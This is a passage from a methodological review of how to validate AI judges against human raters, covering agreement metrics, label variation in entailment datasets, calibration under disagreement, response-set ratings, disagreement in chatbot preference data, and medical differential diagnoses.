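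He and colleagues also tried two methods that combine several judgments, both running on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. In CodeVisionary, agents score an item separately and then negotiate. SE-Jury merges the scores from different judging strategies. For readability, the two methods had alphas of 0.52 and 0.46, compared with 0.40 for the held-out human, but neither difference was significant. When He and colleagues compared the judge and each held-out rater with the same eight raters, CodeVisionary's lead over the held-out raters was a significant 0.16. CodeVisionary matched people on conciseness, but its alpha for fluency was only 0.02 in Java and 0.09 in Python.

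These results may understate what the newer models can do. Alpha, unlike correlation, penalises a constant offset, which calibration could remove. The prompts were also chosen for older models.

Skewed labels can also lower alpha, as they did on the unanimous "Why" messages, where Opus 4.8 had an alpha of −0.03. Elangovan and colleagues found a similar case in 26 unanimous comparisons between two chatbots' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of them, but alpha was −0.05 because people preferred the same chatbot 92% of the time.

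### Human-Ceiling Agreement

For readers who need one score per judge, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). It compares the judge with individual ratings, so it needs no pooled label and no agreement groups. Each item has three average distances, in points on the rating scale:

- h, the distance between two annotators
- d, the distance between the judge and an annotator
- r, the distance between an annotator and a random scorer, which draws its scores in the proportions that people used over the whole benchmark

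An item's weight w is r − h, or zero if people are further from each other than from the random scorer. The score is then:

HCA = Σ w(r − d) / Σ w(r − h)

A judge no better than the random scorer gets 0, and one as close to the annotators as they are to each other gets 1.

He and colleagues illustrate this with three items on a 1–5 scale, assuming that all five scores are equally common. The first has ratings 5, 5 and 5, so h = 0, r = 2 and w = 2. The second has 4, 4 and 3, so h = 0.67, r = 1.33 and w = 0.67. The third has 1, 3 and 5, so h = 2.67 and r = 1.73, and it drops out because h exceeds r. If the judge gives the first two items a 4, its distances are 1 and 0.33, and its HCA is 2.67/4.44 = 0.60.

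| Criterion | Original judge | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy, Java | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Conciseness, Java | 0.29 | −0.32 | −0.35 | −0.42 |
| Content adequacy, Python | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Commit messages, What | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Commit messages, Why | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Readability | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

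QwQ-32B, an open model, scored highest on "Why", at 0.91. On conciseness in Java, all three newer models did worse than the random scorer. The readability scores look high, but people disagreed so much that their ratings were only slightly closer to one another than to random scores. The confidence intervals for readability are too wide to rank the judges.

The weighting reduces the influence of contested items. On "Why", they are 50% of the messages but carry 17% of the weight. The drawback is that a few unanimous items can dominate, as on "What", where 34 of the 400 messages carry 46% of the weight.

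A score of 1 is also harder to reach than it seems. An item gets a high weight when its annotators happen to agree, and this chance agreement lowers h without bringing a new annotator's ratings any closer to theirs. If all items were equally good and ratings differed only by chance, a new annotator would do no better than the random scorer and would get an HCA of about 0. HCA therefore exaggerates how far a judge is from a typical person, particularly when there are few raters.

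A score above 1 does not necessarily mean that a judge assesses readability better than the panel does. CodeVisionary reached 1.13 on readability, so its ratings were closer to the students' ratings than those were to each other. A judge that always gave the panel's median would also score above 1. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proves a similar result for its own test, in which the ideal judge predicts the annotators' average or majority vote.

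### What a single rating rules out

With one rating per item, researchers can measure how well the judge agrees with that rating, but they have no human baseline. The checks in this section need more raters:

| Check | Ratings needed per item |
|---|---|
| Sorting items by human agreement | 2 |
| Judge as one more rater, compared in pairs | 2 |
| Human-Ceiling Agreement | 2 |
| Human in the judge's place | 3 |
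| Held-out human against the median of the rest | 3, preferably 4 or more |
| Separate groups for choosing and scoring items | 6 |

With three raters, the held-out human is compared with the median of only two ratings, which removes little noise. He et al. therefore recommend at least four raters for the matched baseline. To assess selection effects on the code summaries, they relied on putting the human in the judge's place.

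Two further tests give a yes-or-no answer on whether a judge can replace an annotator, and both need at least three annotators. The test by Calderon and colleagues compares the judge with each annotator in turn on how closely they match the remaining annotators. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, after an allowance for its lower cost. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough. No judge passed on SummEval with instructions alone, but GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed after seeing four rated examples, which probably corrected their use of the scale.

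*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the same people rate every item. The test replaces one of three human ratings with the judge's and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small margin, by default 10% of the existing disagreement. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the judge passed in 71 of 201 cases. This result is more favourable to judges than those for software engineering, partly because of the margin. A rough calculation from He and colleagues' pairwise figures suggests that the original judges would stay within the margin on two of the nine comparisons, "Why" and readability, before allowing for sampling error.

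Passing the test means little if people barely agree, since even random answers began to pass when human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, a threshold the readability benchmark barely meets. The test worked well on photographs with known correct labels, passing eight of the nine judge and prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people and none of the 36 less accurate ones.

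About 100 items are often enough for this test, so it doesn't require relabelling a whole single-annotator benchmark. MLLM-as-a-Judge has 5,717 answers, and two extra ratings on each of 100 randomly chosen answers would make the test possible.

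## A hundred labels per sentence pair: separating disagreement from error

Three ratings per item are enough to compare a judge with a person, but they show little about how opinions divide on any one item. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items, including 3,113 sentence pairs from MNLI and a similar dataset, SNLI. Annotators labeled each pair as entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. The SNLI and MNLI pairs in the collection, ChaosNLI, are all ones on which exactly three of the five original annotators had agreed.

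Nie and colleagues expected careful people to disagree, so they judged workers by their accuracy on pairs with an obvious answer rather than by agreement. About 40% of applicants failed the entry test, and the researchers later blocked another 14% for poor accuracy. The remaining workers got about 92% of the obvious pairs right, so when a few of a pair's hundred labels differ from the rest, those few may be mistakes.

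The majority label from the hundred annotators differed from the original majority label on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. For example, three of five people had said that a woman wearing headphones on a bench was listening to music, but 93 of the hundred said this was undetermined. Some reversals are unsurprising because the original votes were close, and the reversed pairs make up only 4–5% of the full sets they came from. But the larger panels' majorities were much more stable. When Nie and colleagues asked another hundred people about a sample of the pairs, the new majority matched that of the first hundred on 94% of SNLI pairs and 86% of MNLI pairs, but matched the original label on only 78% and 66%.

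One pair split the hundred people evenly, with fifty choosing entailment and fifty choosing neutral. The first sentence describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the second says the person is falling to safety with it. Both answers are defensible, since parachutes normally bring people down safely but the first sentence doesn't mention a landing. Three of the original five annotators had chosen entailment, so that became the correct answer.

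If the population is evenly split between entailment and neutral, a judge that answers "entailment" has a 50% chance of matching the majority label from any odd number of annotators, whether 1 or 99. More annotators do improve the estimate of the share who choose entailment. The standard deviation of that estimate is 22 percentage points with five people and 5 points with a hundred. In the J + A/m model, with entailment counted as 1 and neutral as 0, a judge that predicts 0.5 has no error on this pair, and the annotator variance is 0.25.

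### Calibration to a majority label

Some judges report a probability with each answer. They are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers usually test this by grouping answers by confidence, comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averaging the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, show that this test fails when "correct" means matching the majority. They consider an ideal model that gives each label exactly the share of people who would choose it:

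1. On a pair where 60% of people choose entailment and 40% choose neutral, the ideal model gives entailment a probability of 60%.
2. Entailment is the majority label, so the answer counts as correct.
3. The same happens on every such pair, so the model's accuracy is 100% and its confidence is 60%.
4. The test records a gap of 40 points. To close it, the model would have to claim 100% confidence and hide the disagreement.

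On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, the ideal model had a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a small language model that was right on only 74% of the pairs, had a lower calibration error of 0.14. Baan and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. RoBERTa's calibration error fell to 0.03. They also measured the distance between its probabilities and the human shares, which is the amount of probability that would have to move from one label to another to match the shares. The average distance fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. After the correction, RoBERTa made fewer very bad predictions but also fewer nearly perfect ones.

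A probability can still be calibrated to the majority if it means the chance that most people would choose a label. The ideal model would then report 100% on the 60–40 pair, because it always identifies the majority label correctly. The problem is using the same number for the chance that the next person will agree.

Comparing a judge with the share of annotators who chose each label avoids confusing disagreement with error, but it requires many labels. On an evenly split pair, even the ideal model would be 0.19 away, on average, from the shares in a panel of five, which is almost as far as RoBERTa's average after temperature scaling. With a hundred labels, the ideal model's distance would be about 0.04.

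### What one, several and repeated ratings reveal

A hundred labels from a hundred people don't show whether each person would give the same label again, so they can't separate the two parts of the annotator variance A in Lail's model. One part is within-annotator noise, the variation in one person's ratings of an item from one occasion to the next. The other is between-annotator disagreement, the variation between the ratings that different people would settle on with unlimited care.

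| Ratings of each item | What they identify |
|---|---|
| One person, once | neither part, since both are mixed with judge error |
| Several people, once each | the sum, A |
| Several people, at least twice each | both parts |

Half the average squared difference between two people's ratings of an item estimates A. Half the average squared difference between one person's two ratings of the item estimates the noise, and subtracting this from A leaves the disagreement. If the two averages are 1.62 and 0.54, then A is 0.81, the noise is 0.27 and the disagreement is 0.54.

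Few researchers collect the necessary data. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. They also ran a small experiment in which 16 people labelled 50 items in each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. On the entailment task, people repeated their own label 72.6% of the time and matched another person's 58.6% of the time.

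For categorical labels, variation is measured by the chance that two labels differ instead of half the squared difference. That chance was 41.4% for labels from different people and 27.4% for labels from the same person, so about two-thirds of the variation on these entailment items was within-annotator noise. Across all four tasks the share was higher, at about 77%. These figures are rough, since the items were chosen for their high disagreement and some workers may have been inattentive, but they cast doubt on the idea that variation comes mainly from people with different settled opinions. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) supports that idea with the finding that annotators who could choose several labels chose only one in 83% of responses, but a person can give a clear answer on both occasions and still change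 it.

Within-annotator noise isn't the same as annotation error, though. An annotator who misunderstands the instructions may make the same mistake twice, and that error counts as disagreement between annotators. Noise can also include labels that aren't wrong, because an annotator who sees two defensible readings may choose a different one each time. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use self-agreement to distinguish ambiguous items from subjective ones, but it didn't predict how two experts classified the items. The experts agreed poorly with each other, so the test had little chance of succeeding.

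### Asking annotators to reconsider

Identifying errors takes a second round like the one Weber-Genzel and colleagues ran, in which annotators judged their own and each other's reasons. In the first round, four annotators labeled 500 of the MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI and gave a reason for each label. They could give a pair more than one label, and they produced 1,933 labels with reasons. In the second round, they approved 88.6% of their own. A label counted as an error for a pair if nobody who had given it still approved their own reason.

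| | All labels | Approved by their own author | Approved by at least two of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels with reasons | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Different labels, added up over the 500 pairs | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

By this definition, 129 of the 878 labels were errors. The pairs began with 378 labels beyond the first for each pair, and errors account for at most about a third of these, so most of the variation was not error in this sense. Errors were less common among neutral labels (6%) than among entailment (20%) and contradiction (25%) labels.

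The rise in agreement to 0.69 is weaker evidence, because removing labels that other people reject almost always increases agreement. In self-judgment, the annotators saw everyone's reasons before deciding on their own, so some may have withdrawn a defensible label because another reason was more persuasive.

They also differed in how readily they withdrew labels. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* fits a statistical model to the same data and finds that the odds of withdrawal varied widely between annotators but hardly at all between sentence pairs. An annotator one standard deviation above the average had about 3.3 times the average odds, though this is a rough estimate from only four people. The 11.4% of labels that annotators did not approve on reviewing their own work therefore partly reflects how strict these four people were with themselves.

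Counting every departure from the consensus as an error would make ambiguous pairs look much more error-prone. In the same analysis, ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of such departures, but annotators were less likely to withdraw their labels on them. The higher odds are partly built in, because ambiguity was measured from the same labels. The lower likelihood of withdrawal is more informative, because it suggests that many minority labels on ambiguous pairs are deliberate. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for this kind of variation and argued for keeping it in the data.

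Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether errors could be found without asking their authors. Each method ranked the 878 labels by how suspicious they were, and the researchers counted the errors among the top 100:

| Basis for suspicion | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 15 |
| Few of ChaosNLI's hundred people chose the label | 35 |
| Few of the four annotators chose the label | 42 |
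| GPT-4 found the reasons unconvincing | 46 |
| The other annotators rarely approved the reasons | 47 |

Even with a hundred labels per pair, about two-thirds of the least popular labels were not errors. Written reasons helped separate errors from disagreement more than the extra labels did, but even with those reasons, more than half of the flagged labels had an author who stood by them.

### Separating disagreement from the judge's ignorance

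More labels can't make people agree about the parachute, but they can correct a judge that expects everyone to choose entailment. Lail's method estimates which items would benefit from further labels. It has four steps:

1. The judge predicts the share of people who would choose each label.
2. A regression estimates how many real labels this prediction is worth. It uses information such as the judge's stated confidence, the variation between prompts and the item's similarity to items with labels.
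3. The method adds any real labels for the item to these imaginary ones. The totals define a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a probability to every possible division of opinion.
4. It splits the uncertainty about the next label into expected human disagreement and ignorance about how opinion is divided.

Lail mainly measures uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all labels are equally likely, but a version based on squared error is easier to calculate. In that version, total uncertainty is the chance that two labels drawn from the estimated shares differ. If the real and imaginary labels add up to T, ignorance makes up 1/(T + 1) of the total uncertainty.

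Suppose the judge predicts an even split between entailment and neutral for two items, and each prediction counts as five labels. The first item has no real labels, so its total uncertainty is 0.50 and its ignorance is 0.50/6, or 0.083. The second has ten real labels, five each way, so its total uncertainty is also 0.50 but its ignorance is only 0.50/16, or 0.031. Ranking by total uncertainty would give the two items equal priority for another label, even though that label would reduce ignorance much more for the first.

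Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice whose true probabilities are known. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would turn out. The descriptions ranged from uninformative to nearly complete, and up to ten actual rolls served as labels. Estimated disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the die's true randomness and −0.12 with the error in the estimated shares. Estimated ignorance had a correlation of 0.66 with the error and 0.08 with the randomness. The method therefore separated randomness from error, but this was easier because the regression was given the level of detail in each description.

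The judge's stated confidence was almost useless. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, and 15 when it was detailed enough for almost perfect predictions.

For each of the 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, the judge predicted what share of the hundred people chose each label. Lail measured its error by adding up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares, which gives a number from 0 to 2. The average error was 0.458, almost three times the difference of 0.158 between two random halves of the human labels. This comparison slightly favors the judge because both halves contain sampling noise. An exact prediction would differ from either half of the labels by only about 0.11. The judge's confidence nevertheless averaged 90 out of 100.

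Lail then revealed between zero and ten labels per pair and compared ways of choosing the 10% of pairs that should get more labels. The table shows the total error removed across the 311 chosen pairs.

| Pairs chosen | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| At random | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty (entropy) | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

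Ranking by total uncertainty was no better than choosing at random. Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error, but choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did as well, to within the noise. The regression had treated nearly every prediction as worth about five labels, so the ranking depended largely on the number of real labels. Lail's planned comparison used a related score, the expected benefit of one more label, which removed 12.7 units. The evidence that this score beat total uncertainty was inconclusive, and the result of 15.0 came from an exploratory comparison. For a benchmark like ChaosNLI, counting labels is the simpler choice. Lail's method could do better where the judge's predictions are much more reliable for some kinds of item than others, but no public dataset with enough labels can be used to test this.

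### Can models predict how people will disagree?

A judge that accurately predicted what share of annotators chose each label would reduce the need for large panels. But on MNLI pairs, the predictions of the nine models that Nie and colleagues tested in 2020 were no closer to the human shares than a guess of one-third for each label. This is not surprising, because those models had learned from majority labels.

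More recent systems do better when they can learn about the annotators. In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) report on a competition in which 15 teams predicted label shares on up to four datasets, one of them based on the first-round labels of Weber-Genzel and colleagues. The baseline always predicts the most frequent distribution in the training data. Distances can be compared within a row but not between rows.

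| Task | Annotators in total | Baseline's distance | Best system's distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 4 | 3.231 | 0.983 | 70% |
| Entailment | 4 | 0.595 | 0.233 | 61% |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 1.170 | 0.746 | 36% |
| Irony | 506 | 0.518 | 0.422 | 19% |

The improvement was largest on the two datasets where the same four people had labelled everything. The three best teams overall predicted each annotator's label and then combined the predictions. On the four-person datasets, these teams also used the reasons annotators had written. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the results show that systems can learn the habits of particular people, but not that a judge can predict the opinions of people it has no data on.

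Without such training, models are poor at matching how people's emotion labels vary. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four models to assign each of 2,000 Reddit comments to one of 28 categories. They collected 40 answers per comment from each model and compared the share of answers in each category with the shares from three to five human annotators. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average divergence was between 0.45 and 0.59, compared with 0.30 for a small RoBERTa model trained on the same kind of data. The models' uncertainty also had only a weak rank correlation with the annotators' (0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa). Adjusting the models' probabilities afterwards reduced the divergence by at most 14%.

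Part of the divergence comes from the small human panels, and part from the models' mistakes. Even on comments where all the annotators agreed, the four models had divergences of 0.31 to 0.56, while RoBERTa's was 0.10. Repeated sampling may also understate what the models can do. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that asking a model directly for the share of people who would choose a label worked better than sampling its answers in more than 90% of comparisons.

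Ni and colleagues tested models on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. Asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step usually improved their predictions. But models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, did worse than the chat models on items where people strongly disagreed. In most of the cases the researchers read, the reasoning models reasoned as if everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way.

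The result on disputed items partly reflects how Ni and colleagues chose them. On each item, between a third and half of the annotators were in the minority, so a constant guess of 50% would never be off by more than 17 percentage points. The language models' errors averaged 19 to 29 points, depending on the task and setting. A model that strongly favors one answer will do badly on such a set, even if it is good at telling disputed items from ordinary ones. On randomly chosen items, the reasoning models had no clear disadvantage.

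Small models trained on thousands of human labels predicted the shares better than the language models on most of the tasks. They failed on randomly chosen chatbot preferences, where their predicted disagreement was almost unrelated to the real disagreement. Of the three tasks, that one is the closest to what AI judges do, and the best language model's predictions on it had a correlation of only 0.23 with how much people disagreed.

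## Rating questions with more than one defensible answer

Each of the hundred people who labelled the parachute sentences had to choose one answer. Some of the fifty who chose entailment may have thought neutral was reasonable too, but their labels don't show it. Most judge benchmarks collect ratings this way, which can lead them to rank a worse judge first, however many people rate each item.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for questions that a rater could reasonably answer in more than one way. Suppose a user posts a photo of a crooked bookshelf, a chatbot replies "Nice work, genius", and raters have to say whether the reply is toxic. It is friendly teasing if the user has been joking, but an insult if the user was asking for help. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*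 distinguishes two causes, missing context and poorly defined concepts. Both apply here if raters can't see the rest of the conversation and haven't been told whether mild sarcasm counts as toxic.

### Forced choices and response sets

A forced-choice question asks for the one option that fits best. A response-set question asks for every option that could reasonably apply, so a rater can answer "toxic", "not toxic" or both. Guerdan and colleagues argue that forced choices can mislead people who are selecting a judge:

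1. On some items, people and judges find both answers reasonable.
2. When they have to choose, they may settle the matter differently. People might give the chatbot the benefit of the doubt, while a cautious judge answers "toxic".
3. The agreement between their choices then depends partly on whether they share this habit, and only partly on whether they find the same answers reasonable.
4. A judge that misreads the items can therefore score higher than one that reads them as people do, if its habit happens to offset its misreading.

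The table adapts an example from Guerdan and colleagues to a single reply. The judges' percentages come from asking each judge the same question many times.

| | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Both are reasonable | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Choice when both are reasonable | not toxic | toxic | toxic |
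| **Forced choice is "toxic"** | **40%** | **40%** | **50%** |
| Response set includes "toxic" | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Response set includes "not toxic" | 60% | 100% | 60% |

Judge A's forced choices match people's exactly, but it never rates "toxic" as the only reasonable answer, while 40% of people do. Judge B gives the same response sets as people and differs only in how it chooses when both answers are reasonable, which puts its forced choices 10 points off. A filter that blocks any reply at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic should block this one, based on people's response sets. It would do so using judge B's ratings but not judge A's.

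Adding up the squared differences in the last two rows gives an error of 0.17 for judge A and 0 for judge B. Guerdan and colleagues give 0.01 for judge A because they left the answers that include both options out of its last row, and correcting this makes their example stronger.

### Why more annotators don't solve the problem

If 40% of people choose "toxic", the share of people who find that answer reasonable could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, since everyone who chose "not toxic" might also have accepted "toxic". Using 1,000 annotators would reduce the standard error of the forced-choice share to about 1.5 percentage points but would not narrow this range. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even unlimited, error-free forced choices cannot determine people's response sets (the answers they find reasonable) unless each possible set has its own option.

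In the J + A/m formula, the consensus is the average of people's forced choices, which includes their habits in doubtful cases. Extra annotators bring the label closer to that average, but they don't remove the judge error that comes from a judge having different habits.

Several ratings per item are still useful. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, only one to three ratings per item led to poor choices of judge, regardless of the agreement measure.

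Whether forced choices are the wrong thing to measure also depends on the purpose. Predicting which answer the next rater will pick also requires predicting that rater's habits, and judge A does this better for the reply in the table. Response sets are the better target for a filter that should catch everything people could reasonably object to.

### Eleven tasks with simulated response sets

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks covering toxic comments, entailment and similar reasoning questions, the four SummEval criteria, factual accuracy and chatbot dialogue. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. Each model answered both forms of the question ten times for each item.

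For each task, the researchers picked the judge that did best on a given agreement measure, then checked how it performed in two practical uses. For content filtering, they measured decision consistency, the share of items that the judge and people would both allow or both block. For prevalence estimation, they compared the share of outputs that the judge would count as, for example, toxic with the share that people would.

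Judges chosen by the usual forced-choice measures performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. For toxicity, performance here means decision consistency. When judging the fluency of news summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. The size of the problem varied by task, and on SNLI the judge that scored best on a standard agreement measure was also the best at estimating prevalence.

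Guerdan and colleagues collected real response sets from the judges but simulated the human ones, because the datasets contain only forced choices. The simulation uses a single number, β, which is the probability that someone who chose the negative option, such as "not toxic", would also accept the positive one. If 40% of people choose "toxic" for a comment and β is 0.3, the share who find "toxic" reasonable is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 58%, which moves the comment across a 50% threshold.

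The experiments therefore show only how badly forced choices could mislead. Their actual effect depends on β for real people. Guerdan and colleagues varied β over the range they had measured for judges, which was 0.10 to 0.53 on fluency. People's values may often be lower, since annotators in the entailment study mentioned earlier usually chose only one label even when they could choose several.

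KL divergence, a cheaper alternative that compares the full distributions of forced choices, did almost as well as response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Its value depends on whether the human or the judge distribution comes first. Guerdan and colleagues recommend putting the human distribution first in their main text but favour the reverse in an appendix caption, so anyone using KL divergence should test both orders.

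Some design choices probably enlarged the advantage of response sets. Guerdan and colleagues selected toxicity comments on which raters disagreed. They also used response sets to define success in both practical uses, which favours an agreement measure built from the same sets. For SummEval they used eight ratings per summary, presumably from both the experts and the crowd workers, so some of the disagreement would come from combining two panels that applied the criteria differently.

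### The extra data needed

A benchmark with forced-choice labels doesn't need complete relabelling. Guerdan and colleagues estimate β from a small set of paired ratings, in which the same person answers an item both ways. They give the number of pairs as 100 in the main text and 200 in the appendix, with one pair per item. If 60 of 100 raters choose "not toxic" and β is 0.3, the estimate of β has a standard error of about 0.06. An error of that size would shift the estimated 58% in the example above by about 3.5 points.

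Judges chosen with this small sample were almost as good as those chosen with complete response sets. However, the simulation gave every item in a task the same β, as the method assumes. In practice, hardly anyone who calls "Good morning" not toxic would also accept "toxic", while many might accept both labels for the bookshelf reply. An average β would overstate the doubt about the greeting and understate it about the bookshelf reply.

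Guerdan and colleagues also simulated careless human ratings, using 50 artificial judges. Carelessness changed the ranking of judges less than differences in habit did. This result partly follows from the design, since the errors affected only the human ratings and were unrelated to the differences between judges. Errors skewed towards one answer did distort estimates of how common toxic outputs were.

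### What people disagree about when they compare answers

Response sets capture an individual annotator's doubt. Annotators can also disagree when each is sure of a different answer, and preference data contains a lot of this disagreement.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people compared pairs of chatbot answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Annotators preferred different answers on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where everyone's preference was slight or absent. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each answer had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better.

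The researchers read samples of these disputed pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear request from the user | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
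| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 160% because a pair can have several causes. The shares are rough. Zhang and colleagues developed the categories on 100 pairs from each dataset, and three of them then coded 50 more from each. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

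The earlier figure that pure error explains fewer than a quarter of disagreements comes from these datasets, but "error" here refers to mistakes in the chatbots' answers, which some annotators missed and others noticed but considered unimportant. An annotator who missed a false statement would probably withdraw the rating after seeing it, but one who thought it trivial might not, so the share of annotation error in the earlier sense is unknown. It would be below 14% and 24% if annotators rarely made mistakes on the pairs in the other categories.

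Only about a fifth of disputed pairs involved an unclear request. Disagreements over length were about twice as common, and response sets would help less with those, because a rater who prefers short answers and one who prefers long ones would each mark only one option as reasonable. The question "which answer is better?" is still ambiguous because it doesn't specify how much length should count.

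The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested usually declared a winner even when people disagreed about which answer was better. On MultiPref, it did so in 74% of disputed pairs, compared with 73% of pairs on which people agreed that one answer was better. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% and 65%.

When people disagreed over whether a chatbot should have refused a request, the judge favoured the answer that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. For unclear requests, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to those that asked what the user meant. Guerdan and colleagues describe patterns of this kind, which would affect how a judge ranks chatbots with different policies on refusing or asking for clarification.

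### Would clearer instructions be enough?

Benchmark builders could write better questions. *Thomson* (2026) cites an analysis of guidelines for human evaluation in language research that found at least one flaw in 77% of them. The flaws it looked for included ambiguous definitions and unclear rating scales.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) provides the clearest evidence that instructions matter. In its hate speech experiment, one group of annotators said whether they personally felt that a post was hateful, while another used detailed guidelines to decide whether it met the criteria for hate speech. Agreement was 0.20 in the first group and 0.78 in the second, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does. A control group without the detailed guidelines reached 0.15, so the guidelines themselves seem to have raised agreement.

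If we treat kappa as the approximate reliability of one rating, then by the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of about 20 annotators from the control group would be as reliable as one annotator with guidelines.

But the two kinds of label measure different things. The guidelines led annotators to apply someone else's definition instead of their own views. A company enforcing a written policy needs labels of this kind, but they are less useful for finding out which chatbot answers people like. Telling raters to always prefer the shorter of two adequate answers would settle many disputes over length, but the ratings would no longer show how many people prefer more detail.

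Narrower questions don't always produce agreement either. For *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared 23 pairs of answers, first overall and then on specific attributes. Agreement on individual pairs ranged from 0.40 to 1.00 for overall preference and from 0.58 to 1.00 for attributes. AI judges had disagreed on almost all of these pairs, so the results are weak evidence about typical items.

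Models can benefit from clearer instructions too. In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025), rewriting the guidelines for an AI annotator raised its F1 score against existing human labels from 0.36 to 0.58. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false labels. The guidelines were rewritten to help the model reproduce those human labels, so the gain doesn't show that the labels were the only defensible ones.

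Guerdan and colleagues recommend the smaller change of adding a "maybe" option where possible and telling raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. This keeps information that a forced choice loses. In their simulations, one rating per item on such a question was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings on a question that didn't tell raters how to answer when both were reasonable.

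A single extra option isn't enough for a five-point scale, which has 31 possible response sets. Guerdan and colleagues avoided this problem on SummEval by counting ratings of 4 and 5 as positive and the rest as negative. A benchmark could instead ask raters for the lowest and highest scores they consider defensible, though Guerdan and colleagues did not test this. If most raters answered 2 and 4 for a summary, much of the width of a two-point interval around the judge's score would be due to the question's ambiguity.

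## Skin diagnoses: when pooled labels make prediction sets too small

Doctors who are unsure of a diagnosis can write a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain what they see. This is much like a response set with an order added. Researchers who build medical benchmarks usually reduce several such lists to one label by a vote. In Google Research's *Using Deep Learning to Inform Differential Diagnoses of Skin Diseases* (2019), the votes of three dermatologists decided the label for each of 3,756 cases, and a model's three most likely diagnoses included that label 93% of the time. The figure doesn't show how often the dermatologists disagreed. Prediction sets calibrated on such votes can be too small to cover the diagnoses that experts consider plausible.

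### A correct set that misses 40% of the experts

Suppose five dermatologists look at a photograph, and three diagnose eczema while two diagnose psoriasis. The majority-vote label is eczema. A prediction set containing only eczema counts as correct, although it leaves out the diagnosis that 40% of the dermatologists gave.

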